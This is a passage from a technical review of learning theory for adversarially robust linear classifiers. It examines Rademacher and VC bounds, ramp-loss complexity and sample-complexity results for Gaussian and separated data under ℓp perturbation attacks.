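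In the first experiment, a larger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap. Robust test accuracy is robust training accuracy minus the gap, so the penalty improves test accuracy only if it reduces the gap by more than it reduces training accuracy. If a penalty lowered training accuracy from 90% to 75% and the gap from 15 points to 5, test accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%. A very large λ sets every weight to zero, so the classifier gives all ten digits the same score. Its gap is then close to zero because it does no better than guessing on either the training or the test images. Yin and colleagues plot only the gap, so their plot doesn't show whether λ = 0.002 gave a better classifier than λ = 0.

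The experiment also has no ℓ2 penalty for comparison. Most penalties that shrink the weights make it harder to fit 1,000 particular images, so they tend to reduce the gap. The theory predicts more specifically that, under an ℓ∞ attack, limiting the ℓ1 norm should work better than limiting the ℓ2 norm. Testing this would require comparing both penalties at matched training accuracy.

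## Bounded losses: does the added term reach the generalization gap?

The added term T mostly does not affect the generalization gap. T is a lower bound on the complexity of worst-case margins, and Yin and colleagues take it as evidence that generalizing under attack is hard. But a classifier's generalization gap is the difference between its average loss on the sample and on the distribution, and an attack that subtracts the same amount from every margin has little effect on that difference.

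### The attack cancels from the average margin

For a given w, the average worst-case margin over the distribution is E[y(w·x)] − ε‖w‖r*, and the average over the sample is (1/n)Σyᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖r*. The difference is

E[y(w·x)] − (1/n) Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ),

which doesn't contain ε. If we measured performance by the average margin, the robust gap would equal the clean gap for every w, every attack norm and every dimension. For ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and inputs of ℓ2 norm at most B, the largest such gap in the class has a mean of at most WB/√n. That is 0.032 for W = B = 1 and n = 1,000, whether d is 196 or 3,136.

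Rademacher complexity includes the attack anyway, through the term −εv‖w‖r*, which vanishes only when the average v of the random signs is zero.

In their textbook, Bandeira and colleagues informally estimate a classifier's generalization gap by splitting the sample at random into two equal halves and comparing the average losses. The difference is 2/n times the sum of the losses, with a plus sign in one half and a minus sign in the other. They then treat the signs as independent coin tosses. In equal halves, however, the signs sum to exactly zero, so the attack has no effect on the difference in margins. With 1,000 independent tosses, the numbers of plus and minus signs typically differ by about 25, and all of T comes from this imbalance.

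The same cancellation happens in the proof of the standard theorem. After the random swaps between the real sample and the imaginary one, each term is a sign times the difference between two values of the same function. If the functions are worst-case margins, ε‖w‖r* cancels inside each difference. It reappears only in the last step, which splits the supremum into one part for each sample. If we cancel it before splitting, the bound on the mean of the largest gap is twice the standard complexity rather than twice the adversarial complexity.

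### From margins to losses

Real losses are not linear in the margin, so the cancellation is no longer exact. The lower bound T still doesn't carry over to the loss, because the contraction lemma only rules out the loss having a much larger complexity than the margins. The loss can still have a much smaller complexity.

Take the earlier distribution in which every input is its label times (1, 0, …, 0), with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, d = 3,136, n = 1,000, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 and the ramp loss with ρ = 0.5:

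- The worst-case margins have complexity 0.083, compared with 0.025 for the clean margins.
- The contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the attacked losses by 0.083/0.5 = 0.167.
- The attacked losses actually have complexity 0.013. Each classifier has the same loss on every example, and this loss can be anything from 0 to 1, so the complexity is ½E|v|. The clean losses have the same complexity.
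- The generalization gap is zero for every classifier, with or without the attack.

An attack can even shrink the largest generalization gap. If ε exceeds the largest absolute entry of every input, no linear classifier has a positive worst-case margin under an ℓ∞ attack. The ramp loss is then 1 for every classifier on every example, so every gap is zero. With a bounded loss, uniform convergence can therefore be easier under attack than without one, contrary to what Yin and colleagues infer from the fact that R_adv is never below R.

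The attack can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose a classifier has margin 1 on half the distribution and 0.6 on the other half. With ρ = 0.5, every clean loss is zero. An attack that subtracts 0.3 leaves margins of 0.7 and 0.3, and the losses become 0 and 0.4. The gap is now 0.4 times the difference between the sample's share of examples with margin 0.6 before the attack and their true share, so it is typically about 0.006 for n = 1,000. The attack affects the gap only by moving margins across the bend in the loss function.

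### Is Rademacher complexity a tight measure of the gap?

Yin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, acknowledging that their lower bound concerns complexity and not generalization. But they add, citing Koltchinskii, that the complexity of a loss class equals the largest gap in that class up to constant factors. If this applied to the worst-case margins, T would be a lower bound on the gap.

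The upper half of the statement is the standard theorem. The lower half needs functions that are centred, meaning that each has mean zero over the distribution. Let G be the mean over samples of the largest absolute gap in the class, and let Ef be the mean of f over the distribution. For centred functions, we can remove the random signs at the cost of a factor of 2:

E sup | (1/n) Σ σᵢ( f(xᵢ) − Ef ) | ≤ 2G.

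The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) uses this inequality on a sum of centred vectors and cites van der Vaart and Wellner's textbook for it. For a function that is not centred, write f as (f − Ef) + Ef. The triangle inequality then gives

E sup | (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ≤ 2G + sup|Ef| · E|v|,

where E|v| is at most 1/√n. A class can therefore have a large complexity without any gap if its functions have large means. The simplest case is a class of constants, which has positive complexity although a constant has the same average on every sample.

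The left side has an absolute value inside the supremum, unlike the definition of complexity used earlier. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), a set of computer-checked proofs, defines both versions and includes lemmas for converting between them. For linear functions without an attack, the two are equal because the class contains −w whenever it contains w. But for worst-case margins, the absolute value lets the attack term contribute when v is positive as well as when it is negative. This doubles the term's contribution, so the left side is at most R + 2T, with R and T now averaged over samples.

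The correction on the right is at least as large as the attack's share on the left. The classifiers w and −w have mean worst-case margins s − ε‖w‖r* and −s − ε‖w‖r* for some number s, and at least one of these has absolute value ε‖w‖r* or more. So sup|Ef| is at least εWD, where D is the dimension factor, and the correction is at least

εWD · E|v| = 2T.

Subtracting the correction from the left side leaves at most R, so the inequality cannot give a lower bound on G greater than R/2, however large T is. For example, if every input is zero and d = 3,136, the left side and the correction both equal 0.141, and G is zero.

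The remark is close to correct for the attacked losses, the class it mentions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, sup|Ef| is at most 1 and the correction is at most 0.032 for n = 1,000. A loss class with a complexity well above 1/√n must therefore contain a function with a large generalization gap. But Yin and colleagues prove their lower bound for margins, whose means can be as large as εWD, and they do not extend it to the losses.

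### A bound for the ramp loss that does not grow with d

We can also bound the complexity of the attacked losses directly, using only the contraction lemma and the complexity of a class of constants. The calculation below is not a theorem from any of these papers.

Suppose that ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, every input has ℓ2 norm at most B, and the attack is an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε. No clean margin can exceed WB. If ε‖w‖₁ is at least WB, the worst-case margin is zero or negative on every example, and the ramp loss is 1. Subtracting only WB would already have produced a loss of 1. So the loss of every classifier on every example stays the same if we replace ε‖w‖₁ with

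a(w) = min( ε‖w‖₁, WB ).

The contraction lemma, with slope 1/ρ, bounds the complexity of the losses by 1/ρ times the complexity of the functions y(w·x) − a(w). As before, we may choose w separately for the two terms. The linear part contributes at most WB/√n. The constants −a(w) lie between −WB and 0, so they contribute at most ½WB·E|v|, which is at most ½WB/√n. In total, the complexity of the attacked losses is at most

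3WB / (2ρ√n)

for every ε and every d. The table compares this with the bound from the complexity of worst-case margins, (R + T)/ρ, for W = B = 1, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

| Dimension d | Bound from worst-case margins | Bound with the capped attack |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.054/ρ | 0.047/ρ |
| 784 | 0.076/ρ | 0.047/ρ |
| 3,136 | 0.120/ρ | 0.047/ρ |

With ρ = 0.5 and d = 3,136, the complexity term in the bound on the error rate falls from 0.48 to 0.19, compared with 0.13 without an attack.

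The cap matters only when ε√d exceeds B, which here means d above 100. At smaller d, the classifiers that lose the most margin may still classify some examples correctly. Once d exceeds 100, the classifiers that make T grow misclassify every example. The earlier vector with 3,136 entries of 1/56, for example, has a loss of 1 on both the training data and new data.

The same argument works for other norms. If ‖w‖p ≤ W and the inputs have ℓq norm at most B_q, no clean margin exceeds WB_q. An ℓr attack then adds at most WB_q/(2ρ√n) to the bound on the loss complexity, for any r and ε. We can also replace the ramp loss with any other loss that is constant below some margin −τ, if we raise the cap to WB_q + τ.

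The loss doesn't even have to be bounded. The hinge loss keeps rising as the margin falls. When ε‖w‖₁ is above WB, every worst-case margin is negative, and increasing ε‖w‖₁ further raises the loss by the same amount on every example. So the attacked hinge loss equals the hinge loss with the capped attack plus a constant, ε‖w‖₁ − a(w), and the constant cancels from the gap. The largest gap therefore has a mean of at most

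3WB/√n,

or 0.095 in the example, in any dimension. Using the worst-case margins without the cap gives 0.240 at d = 3,136. What the logarithm-free growth with d really describes here is the size of the attacked loss, which can rise by as much as 5.6 on the sample and on the distribution alike.

### VC dimension under attack

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, an older measure of complexity, leads to a similar conclusion without any limit on the weights. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points +1 and −1, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Linear classifiers with an intercept b have VC dimension d + 1.

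Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extend the definition of VC dimension to attacks. They give a classifier a third possible output, "always wrong", for inputs close enough to the boundary that the attacker can obtain either label. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers under attack. For linear classifiers with an intercept, they prove that this dimension is still d + 1 under an ℓr attack of any finite radius.

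This is again due to the attack subtracting the same amount from every example. Take any d + 2 labelled examples and let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) be their clean margins. The d + 1 equations Σcᵢyᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σcᵢyᵢ = 0 have d + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which some cᵢ is not zero. For this solution, Σcᵢmᵢ = 0 whatever w and b are. We can flip all the cᵢ if necessary so that their sum is not negative, and at least one of them is then positive. The worst-case margins satisfy

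Σ cᵢ( mᵢ − ε‖w‖r* ) = −ε‖w‖r* Σ cᵢ ≤ 0.

Suppose some classifier is right under attack on exactly the examples with positive cᵢ. Then no term on the left is negative and at least one is positive, which contradicts the inequality. So no set of d + 2 examples allows every pattern. Some sets of d + 1 examples do, since the attack makes no difference if the points are far enough apart.

Cullina and colleagues also show that if the attacker can change k coordinates by any amount, the VC dimension falls to d + 1 − k, because a useful classifier has to ignore those coordinates. For other kinds of classifiers, they construct cases where an attack makes the VC dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller, so the result is specific to linear classifiers.

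They then bound the number of examples needed for learning. Consider the classifier with the fewest errors on the attacked training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate under attack is within α of the best possible for the class once n reaches a constant times

( V ln(V/α) + ln(1/δ) ) / α²,

where V is the adversarial VC dimension. The radius ε does not appear, and neither does a margin ρ. The dimension does appear, but it is there without an attack too. For d = 784 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 700,000 before the unspecified constant, so it promises nothing for a sample of 1,000. The ramp-loss bound can be useful for such a sample because it depends on the norms of the weights and inputs.

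Yin and colleagues fairly point out that VC bounds usually depend on the number of parameters and are often looser than Rademacher bounds. They also object that the VC result doesn't explain why robust generalization is hard in practice. The result covers the worst distribution for each sample size, and an attack could make particular distributions harder to learn without changing this worst case. But the VC result does rule out the idea that an attack makes linear classifiers as a class much more prone to overfitting.

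### Concave complexity

In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) compares the complexity of attacked and clean linear models using two measures. For Rademacher complexity, Chu gives the familiar upper bound, in which the attack adds at most εWD/√n. For a new measure, concave complexity, Chu writes that the attacked model is "never worse" than the clean one. Chu considers the second comparison more accurate because an attack only shifts the losses.

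Concave complexity measures how much a loss can rise when an input moves. Each classifier has a function of t that gives the largest increase in loss at any training example when the input moves by at most t. The lowest concave curve on or above this function bounds that increase, and the concave complexity is the largest value at t of any such curve in the class. For the linear function w·x, the curve is t‖w‖r*, so the concave complexity of the class is tWD.

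The claim that the attack adds nothing applies to these linear functions before any loss is applied. The attack shifts the function by the same amount, ε‖w‖r*, at every point, which doesn't change its slope. This is another form of the cancellation from the beginning of the section.

With a loss function, the attack can increase the concave complexity. Suppose the class contains one classifier and the sample contains one example with margin 2ρ. Without an attack, the ramp loss stays at 0 until the input has moved far enough to lower the margin by ρ, and reaches 1 when the margin has fallen by 2ρ. The concave curve above it is a straight line with slope ‖w‖r*/(2ρ). An attack that subtracts ρ from the margin removes the flat stretch and doubles the slope. In a class that contains every w with ‖w‖p ≤ W, another classifier will often already have the steeper slope, so the attack does not change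 the complexity.

The more serious limitation is that the clean value, tWD, already contains the dimension factor, so the attack does not add a factor of √d for p = 2 and r = ∞. Concave complexity also does not bound the gap at a fixed t. Chu's theorem requires t to be at least the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, which is the least average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one into the other. In high dimensions this distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d), which is 0.991 for n = 1,000 and d = 784. Halving it would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. Ignoring constants, the bound on the gap in average margin is then about 28 for W = 1, whereas the true mean of the largest gap is at most 0.032 for inputs of ℓ2 norm 1.

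Chu acknowledges the slow rate and recommends the measure for large neural networks, where Rademacher bounds are often useless. Chu also repeats the comparison of digit images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, this time with a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images. The gap was larger at 196 pixels than at 3,136, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Chu considers this consistent with the theory, but n^(−1/d) rises slightly with d, from 0.965 to 0.998 for these sizes, so the theory does not predict a smaller gap for larger images.

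### What remains of the dimension dependence

The theorem of Yin and colleagues still holds. Their upper bound on R_adv leads to a valid bound on the error rate under attack. Their lower bound shows that any proof that bounds the complexity of worst-case margins and then applies contraction must include the dimension factor. The ramp-loss calculation avoids this factor by using a property of the loss that contraction discards.

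A bound on the gap is also not enough to guarantee low test error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that uniform convergence protects against overfitting but not against a poor fit to the training data.

The dimension can still affect the guarantee through the ratio B/ρ. To keep the average ramp loss on the sample low, ρ can't be much larger than the worst-case margins that some classifier achieves, and these may shrink as d grows. Suppose that every input is its label times a vector with all entries equal to 1/√d, so that B = 1. For ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the best classifier gives all coordinates equal weight and has a worst-case margin of

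1 − ε√d.

With ε = 0.1, this margin is 0.5 at d = 25, 0.2 at d = 64 and 0.1 at d = 81. If we set ρ to the margin, the ramp loss on the sample is zero, and for n = 1,000 the complexity term in the bound on the error rate is at most 0.16, 0.44 and 0.92, respectively. Between d = 25 and d = 81, the bound on R_adv rises by only 16%, while 1/ρ rises fivefold. The bound on the error rate grows even though the true gap stays at zero, because all the examples have the same margin.

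The ratio B/ρ behaves differently in the other examples. If every entry of the input is +1 or −1, and multiplying each input by its label gives the same vector for every example, then B is √d, the best worst-case margin ρ is 0.9√d, and B/ρ is 1.11 in every dimension. Adding a black border to an image changes neither B nor ρ, so the capped bound stays the same while the bound from worst-case margins keeps growing. Enlarging the digit images, as Yin and colleagues did, keeps B fixed but lowers the worst-case margins that a classifier of a given ℓ2 norm can achieve, which raises B/ρ.

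## Gaussian classes and well-separated classes: how many examples are needed

A complexity bound gives a number of examples that is enough, but a learner may need far fewer. Showing that an attack raises the number needed requires data that are easy to learn from a few examples without an attacker but hard to learn from the same few with one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found such data for ℓ∞ attacks.

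The model has two Gaussian classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally likely. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ in each coordinate. The mean vector θ has ℓ2 norm √d, so a typical entry has magnitude about 1, and τ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in each coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal.

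Without an attacker, one example is enough for an error rate of at most 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, where ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough. No learning algorithm succeeds with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples.

### The averaging classifier

Both upper bounds use the same classifier, whose weight vector w is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the sample. This average equals θ plus noise of standard deviation τ/√n in each coordinate.

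On a new example, the margin y(w·x) has a mean of about ‖θ‖₂² = d and a standard deviation of about

τ √( d(1 + τ²/n) ).

With n = 1 and a large τ, the standard deviation is roughly τ²√d. The mean is many times larger as long as τ² is much smaller than √d, which gives the limit of d^(1/4) on τ. Although each weight is mostly noise, the noise in w is independent of the noise in the new example, so their products largely cancel when summed.

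An ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise does not cancel in this sum because each weight contributes its absolute value. When noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8τ/√n, so the attack reduces the mean margin from d by about 0.8ετd/√n. The mean margin stays positive only if n exceeds about 0.64ε²τ², which is proportional to ε²√d if τ² is proportional to √d.

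The table applies these formulas to a typical sample, with every entry of θ equal to 1, τ = ½d^(1/4) and ε = ¼.

| Dimension d | Clean error, one example | Error under attack, one example | Examples needed for 1% error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.009% | 5% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 53% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | 117 |

The number of examples needed does grow with √d, but the growth matters little until d is very large. With 784 coordinates, the attack raises the number needed by one. The constants in the paper are too loose to show this. Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√d examples suffice when τ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, which for ε = ¼ is 400 examples at d = 10,000. With noise that low and the same θ, one example is enough until d reaches about 600 million.

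### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw each entry of θ from a standard normal distribution. After seeing n examples, a learner's best estimate of θ is

m = n/(n + τ²) × (the average of yᵢxᵢ).

Given the sample, new positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution centred at m, and new negative examples follow the same distribution centred at −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier, linear or not, is wrong at least half the time on average.

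The entries of m have standard deviation √(n/(n + τ²)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works while n is below roughly ε²τ²/(2 ln d), where the logarithm comes from taking the maximum over d entries.

A better proof can't remove this gap, because averaging is not the best method here. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, determine the lowest possible loss in this problem for every n and the learning rule that achieves it. The best classifier moves each entry of m towards zero by ε and drops those that reach zero. The attacker could cancel the dropped coordinates completely, so putting weight on them would only do harm. With d = 100 million, τ = 50 and ε = ¼, this rule needs about 37 examples for 1% error, compared with 117 for averaging. For a fixed ε, it succeeds with a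 number of examples of order √d/log d, so the lower bound has the right order when θ is random.

This result is solid evidence that the number of extra examples needed for ℓ∞ robustness depends on the dimension. It holds for every learning algorithm, but only on average over θ. A learner that knew something about θ in advance could do better, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge.

The learner also doesn't need a label for every example. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that about √d additional unlabelled examples can close the gap in this model. This is plausible because a classifier trained on one labelled example already labels the others almost perfectly.

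### Does the ratio of norm to margin explain √d?

Standard margin theory bounds the error rate by a constant times √((B/ρ)²/n), where B is the norm of the inputs and ρ is the margin of a weight vector with ℓ2 norm 1. In the Gaussian model, B is about τ√d, which is of order d^(3/4). The best direction, θ/√d, gives an average margin of √d. (B/ρ)² is therefore of order √d, so the bound requires about √d examples even with no attacker. Schmidt and colleagues make the same point, but they give the number as d^(1/4), which is the ratio before squaring.

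The theory therefore predicts that on the order of √d examples are needed both with and without an attack, which is wrong for the case without one. For d = 100 million and τ = 50, the squared ratio is 2,500 without an attack. An attack with ε = ¼ lowers the average margin by a quarter and raises the squared ratio to about 4,400. The averaging classifier actually needs 1 example without the attack and 117 with it.

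Rademacher complexity also fails to reflect the gap. For ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the standard complexity R is about √(d(1 + τ²)/n), and the added term T is at most ½ε√(d/n). The ratio T/R is therefore at most ε/(2τ), or 0.25% in this example, yet the attack multiplies the number of examples needed by 117. The added term badly understates how much harder robust learning is here, though it could badly overstate the difficulty when losses are bounded.

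### Binary inputs

Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input agrees with the matching coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + b, where b is of order d^(−1/4). Without an attacker, one example is again enough. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε below 3b, linear classifiers need at least order ε²d/log d examples. When ε is close to 3b, this bound is of order √d/log d, much as in the Gaussian model. When ε is above 3b, no linear classifier achieves a small error under the attack.

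But a nonlinear classifier can first replace each coordinate with its sign. This undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough. The lower bound in this model therefore applies only to algorithms that return linear classifiers.

Images of handwritten digits are nearly binary, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a thresholding layer greatly reduced how many a network needed for robust accuracy. Thresholding made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

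### The exact rate for Gaussian classes

The Gaussian model above fixes the norm of θ, uses the same noise in every coordinate and allows only ℓ∞ attacks. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) allow any mean θ, any noise covariance Σ and an attack measured in any norm. They study how fast a learner's robust error approaches the best possible robust error as n grows.

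Without an attacker, the difficulty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

κ₀ = 2 √( θᵀΣ⁻¹θ ),

which is the distance between the class means measured in units of noise. The lowest possible error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds κ₀/2. Under attack, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio takes over:

κ = 2 min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √( (θ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − z) ).

The attacker moves the two class means as close together as the budget ε allows, and κ measures the remaining distance between them. For an ℓ∞ attack with unit noise in every coordinate, κ is 2‖(|θ| − ε)₊‖₂.

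Dan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two means θ that have the same κ₀ of 12, using ε = 6/√d and unit noise. If every entry of θ is 6/√d, the attacker cancels the signal and the best robust error is ½. If θ is (6, 0, …, 0), the best robust error is about one in a billion for large d.

For large n, the excess robust error (the amount above the best possible) is of order

e^(−κ²/8) · d/n,

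apart from factors that matter little when κ is large. The upper bound comes from an efficient algorithm, which estimates θ and Σ from the sample, solves for the attacker's best z and uses the weights Σ⁻¹(θ − z). The lower bound covers every algorithm. To prove it, Dan and colleagues start from a clean problem with ratio κ and move the two means apart by an amount that the attacker can exactly undo. The attacked problem is then at least as hard as the clean one.

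The clean rate is the same expression with κ₀ in place of κ. Both contain d/n, so an attack does not add a power of the dimension to the rate. It multiplies the excess error by about

e^((κ₀² − κ²)/8).

(Dan and colleagues' formula for the logarithm of this ratio has the wrong sign, but their discussion draws the right conclusion.)

The excess error can depend on the dimension through this exponent. Take unit noise, ε = 0.1 and d = 784. If every entry of θ is 0.2, the attack halves the distance between the means and multiplies the excess error by about 130,000. If θ has the same ℓ2 norm, 5.6, but only one nonzero entry, the attack multiplies the excess error by 1.7. If we spread that norm evenly over 3,136 coordinates, each entry is 0.1 and the attacker can cancel the signal entirely, while the factor for a single nonzero entry is still 1.7. So the rate supports a dimension-dependent increase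 in excess error under ℓ∞ attacks when the signal is spread over many coordinates.

Most of this increase occurs because the attack makes the problem harder, rather than because it slows learning. In the spread-out case with d = 784, the best possible error rises from about 10⁻⁸ without an attack to 0.26% with one. The ratio of excess error to the best possible error is of order d/n in both settings, up to factors that depend on the signal-to-noise ratio.

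These rates are consistent with the √d result of Schmidt and colleagues because the two cover different sample sizes. The rates apply to samples much larger than d, since the algorithm has to invert an estimated covariance matrix. Schmidt and colleagues study samples far smaller than d.

Dan and colleagues also show that averaging can fail however many examples there are. Its weights converge to θ as the number of examples grows, and θ is the wrong direction if the attack changes the relative strength of the coordinates. One of their simulations uses 50 coordinates, ε = 0.1 and a mean θ with first entry 1.1 and all other entries 0.1. The best classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%, while the error of averaging approaches 19.9%.

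### Classes that are only just separable

With Gaussian classes, some error is unavoidable, and an attack raises the minimum error. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri ask in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2021) whether a gap remains when some linear classifier makes no errors even under attack. They measure the attack in any ℓr norm with r > 1, but the margin and the diameter of the data in the ℓ2 norm.

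Without an attacker, the classifier with the largest margin has an expected error of at most a constant times A²/n, where A is the diameter divided by the margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix A at any value above 20 and consider data with at most this ratio that are separable at radius ε. For every learning algorithm and every n, they find such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times

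d/n.

The clean error on the same data is of order 1/n, so the attack raises the error by a factor of order d. The VC result of Cullina and colleagues also implies a worst case of d/n, but it does not show that the same data are easy without an attacker.

The construction uses d parallel line segments, one for each coordinate direction. Each segment has negative examples in its lower part, positive examples in its upper part, and an empty gap between them that takes up about 44% of its length. The centre of the gap is near the middle of the segment, but its position differs slightly from one segment to the next. For an ℓ∞ attack, each segment has length 4.5ε√d, which makes the gap just wide enough that a hyperplane through all d centres classifies every example correctly under attack, and any other hyperplane fails on some.

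To find this hyperplane, a learner has to locate all d gaps. With n examples, each segment has about n/d, and those closest to the gap are typically a fraction of order d/n of the segment's length from its ends. The learner's hyperplane is off by about this much, and the attacker can exploit the error on a similar share of examples. Without an attacker, the hyperplane only has to pass somewhere through each gap, which is easy because the gaps are wide. The ℓ2 margin is about ε√d, and the diameter is about eight times the margin for any d.

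The theorem is stated for every learning algorithm, but the proof in the appendix considers algorithms that return a linear classifier. The proof therefore supports an increase of order d in the number of examples needed for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack.

However, the increase in the number of examples needed is the same under ℓ2 attacks, for which the dimension factor in the Rademacher bounds is 1 when p = 2, so that factor is not the cause. The increase occurs because the attack uses up the entire margin, and the learner has to identify one exact hyperplane in d dimensions.

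### Separation to spare

The price can disappear if the classes are further apart. Enlarge each class to include every point the attacker can reach, and suppose that some hyperplane has ℓ2 distance at least γ from both enlarged classes. Let Δ be the ℓ2 diameter of the enlarged data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust error is at most a constant times

Δ²/(γ²n).

The algorithm is a perceptron trained on adversarially perturbed inputs. It starts from w = 0 and goes through the examples once. For each example, it computes the worst perturbed input z for the current weights and adds yz to w if the classifier gets z wrong.

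The usual perceptron argument still applies to attacked inputs. Suppose the separating hyperplane passes through the origin and no attacked input has ℓ2 norm above Z. Each update raises the inner product of w with the hyperplane's unit normal by at least γ, and raises ‖w‖₂² by at most Z². After k updates, kγ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ Z√k, so there are at most Z²/γ² updates. If we take the weights from a random point in the pass, the chance of an error on the next attacked example is at most Z²/(γ²n).

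This bound can depend on d through Δ, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it independent of the dimension. An ℓ∞ attack can move an input by ε√d in ℓ2 norm, and Δ includes this movement. In the earlier sample, every input is its label times (1, 0, …, 0). With ε = 0.1, γ is 0.9 in every dimension, but Δ²/γ² is 45 for d = 784 and 161 for d = 3,136, compared with 4 without an attack. The upper bound on R_adv for p = 2 also contains ε√d.

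This growth comes from the proof, since the ramp-loss bound for p = 2 avoids it by using the norm of the clean inputs, although that bound falls only like 1/√n. The perceptron result is an upper bound for one algorithm, and it is not evidence that ℓ∞ robustness requires more examples as the dimension grows when the margin is larger than robustness requires.

### Results from 2026

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) finds a √d gap without the logarithm. The learner is a linear transformer, a simplified language-model architecture that reads labelled examples and then classifies a new input. For a fixed excess error and large d, one example is enough without an attacker, but on the order of √d examples are needed under attack.

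In this result, the mean θ has ℓ2 norm of order √d, the noise is of constant order, and an ℓ2 attack can cancel all but a constant amount of the mean. The learner must therefore find the direction of θ very precisely. For example, suppose d = 10,000, ‖θ‖₂ = 100, the noise level is 1 and the attack radius is 97. Averaging 10 examples gives a unit vector whose average clean margin is 95.3, so the attack makes the average margin negative. With 100 examples, the average clean margin is 99.5 and the robust error falls to about 0.6%, compared with 0.13% for the best classifier.

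Kumano's lower bound covers linear transformers of any depth, which classify the new input with a linear rule. As with the line segments, the extra examples are necessary because the attack leaves little of the margin. The dimension factor for p = 2 is again 1.

For linear classifiers on other data, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that Dohmatob (2024) bounded the error relative to that of the best linear classifier under attack, and that these bounds are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

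*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) settles how many examples are needed in the worst case. For any class of VC dimension V and any kind of attack, a learner can reach a robust error of α with on the order of V/α examples if some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack. Otherwise, on the order of V/α² examples are enough to come within α of the lowest robust error in the class. Both bounds also include a term for the probability of failure. These rates are the same as for ordinary learning. Montasser obtained the first slightly earlier.

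The method trains classifiers on many random subsets of the sample, keeping each example with probability ½, and combines their predictions by vote. Each classifier minimizes the number of errors under attack on its subset. The combined classifier need not belong to the original class; for example, a vote among linear classifiers may not be linear.

For linear classifiers V is d + 1, so separable data never require more than order d/α examples under attack. At a fixed error rate, the factor of d that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found is therefore the largest possible, up to a constant. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness requires no extra examples in the worst case over distributions. Like the VC result of Cullina and colleagues, this is consistent with the gaps above, which concern data that, without an attacker, are easier than the worst case.

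## Sparse and dense targets: which weight norm to penalize

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the rule p ≤ r* favours limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights, but a good classifier may need a much larger radius W in the ℓ1 norm than in the ℓ2 norm. To compare the two limits, Tsilivis and colleagues assume that some true weight vector w* labels every attacked input correctly. Which limit gives the better bound then depends on how many entries of w* and of the inputs are nonzero.

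### A bound based on the true weights

Suppose that training returns the weights with the smallest ℓp norm among those whose worst-case margin is at least 1 on every training example. If w* also has worst-case margins of at least 1, the ℓp norm of the trained weights is at most ‖w*‖p. The ramp loss on the sample is zero for ρ = 1, so only the complexity terms remain in the margin bound. For an ℓ∞ attack, the proof of Proposition 3.2 in the paper bounds the error rate under attack by

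- ‖w*‖₁ · ( 2M√(2 ln(2d)) + ε ) / √n for p = 1,
- ‖w*‖₂ · ( 2B + ε√d ) / √n for p = 2,

plus the usual 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Here M is the largest absolute entry of any input, and B is the largest ℓ2 norm.

The proposition needs two corrections. Its constant in the main text is too small by a factor of up to 4, though the version in the appendix is valid. It also needs to assume that the worst-case margins of w* are at least 1, not just that w* gives the right labels. Without that assumption, repeatedly halving w* would keep every label right while shrinking the complexity terms toward zero. The comparison between p = 1 and p = 2 still holds, because rescaling w* changes both bounds by the same factor.

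### Four combinations

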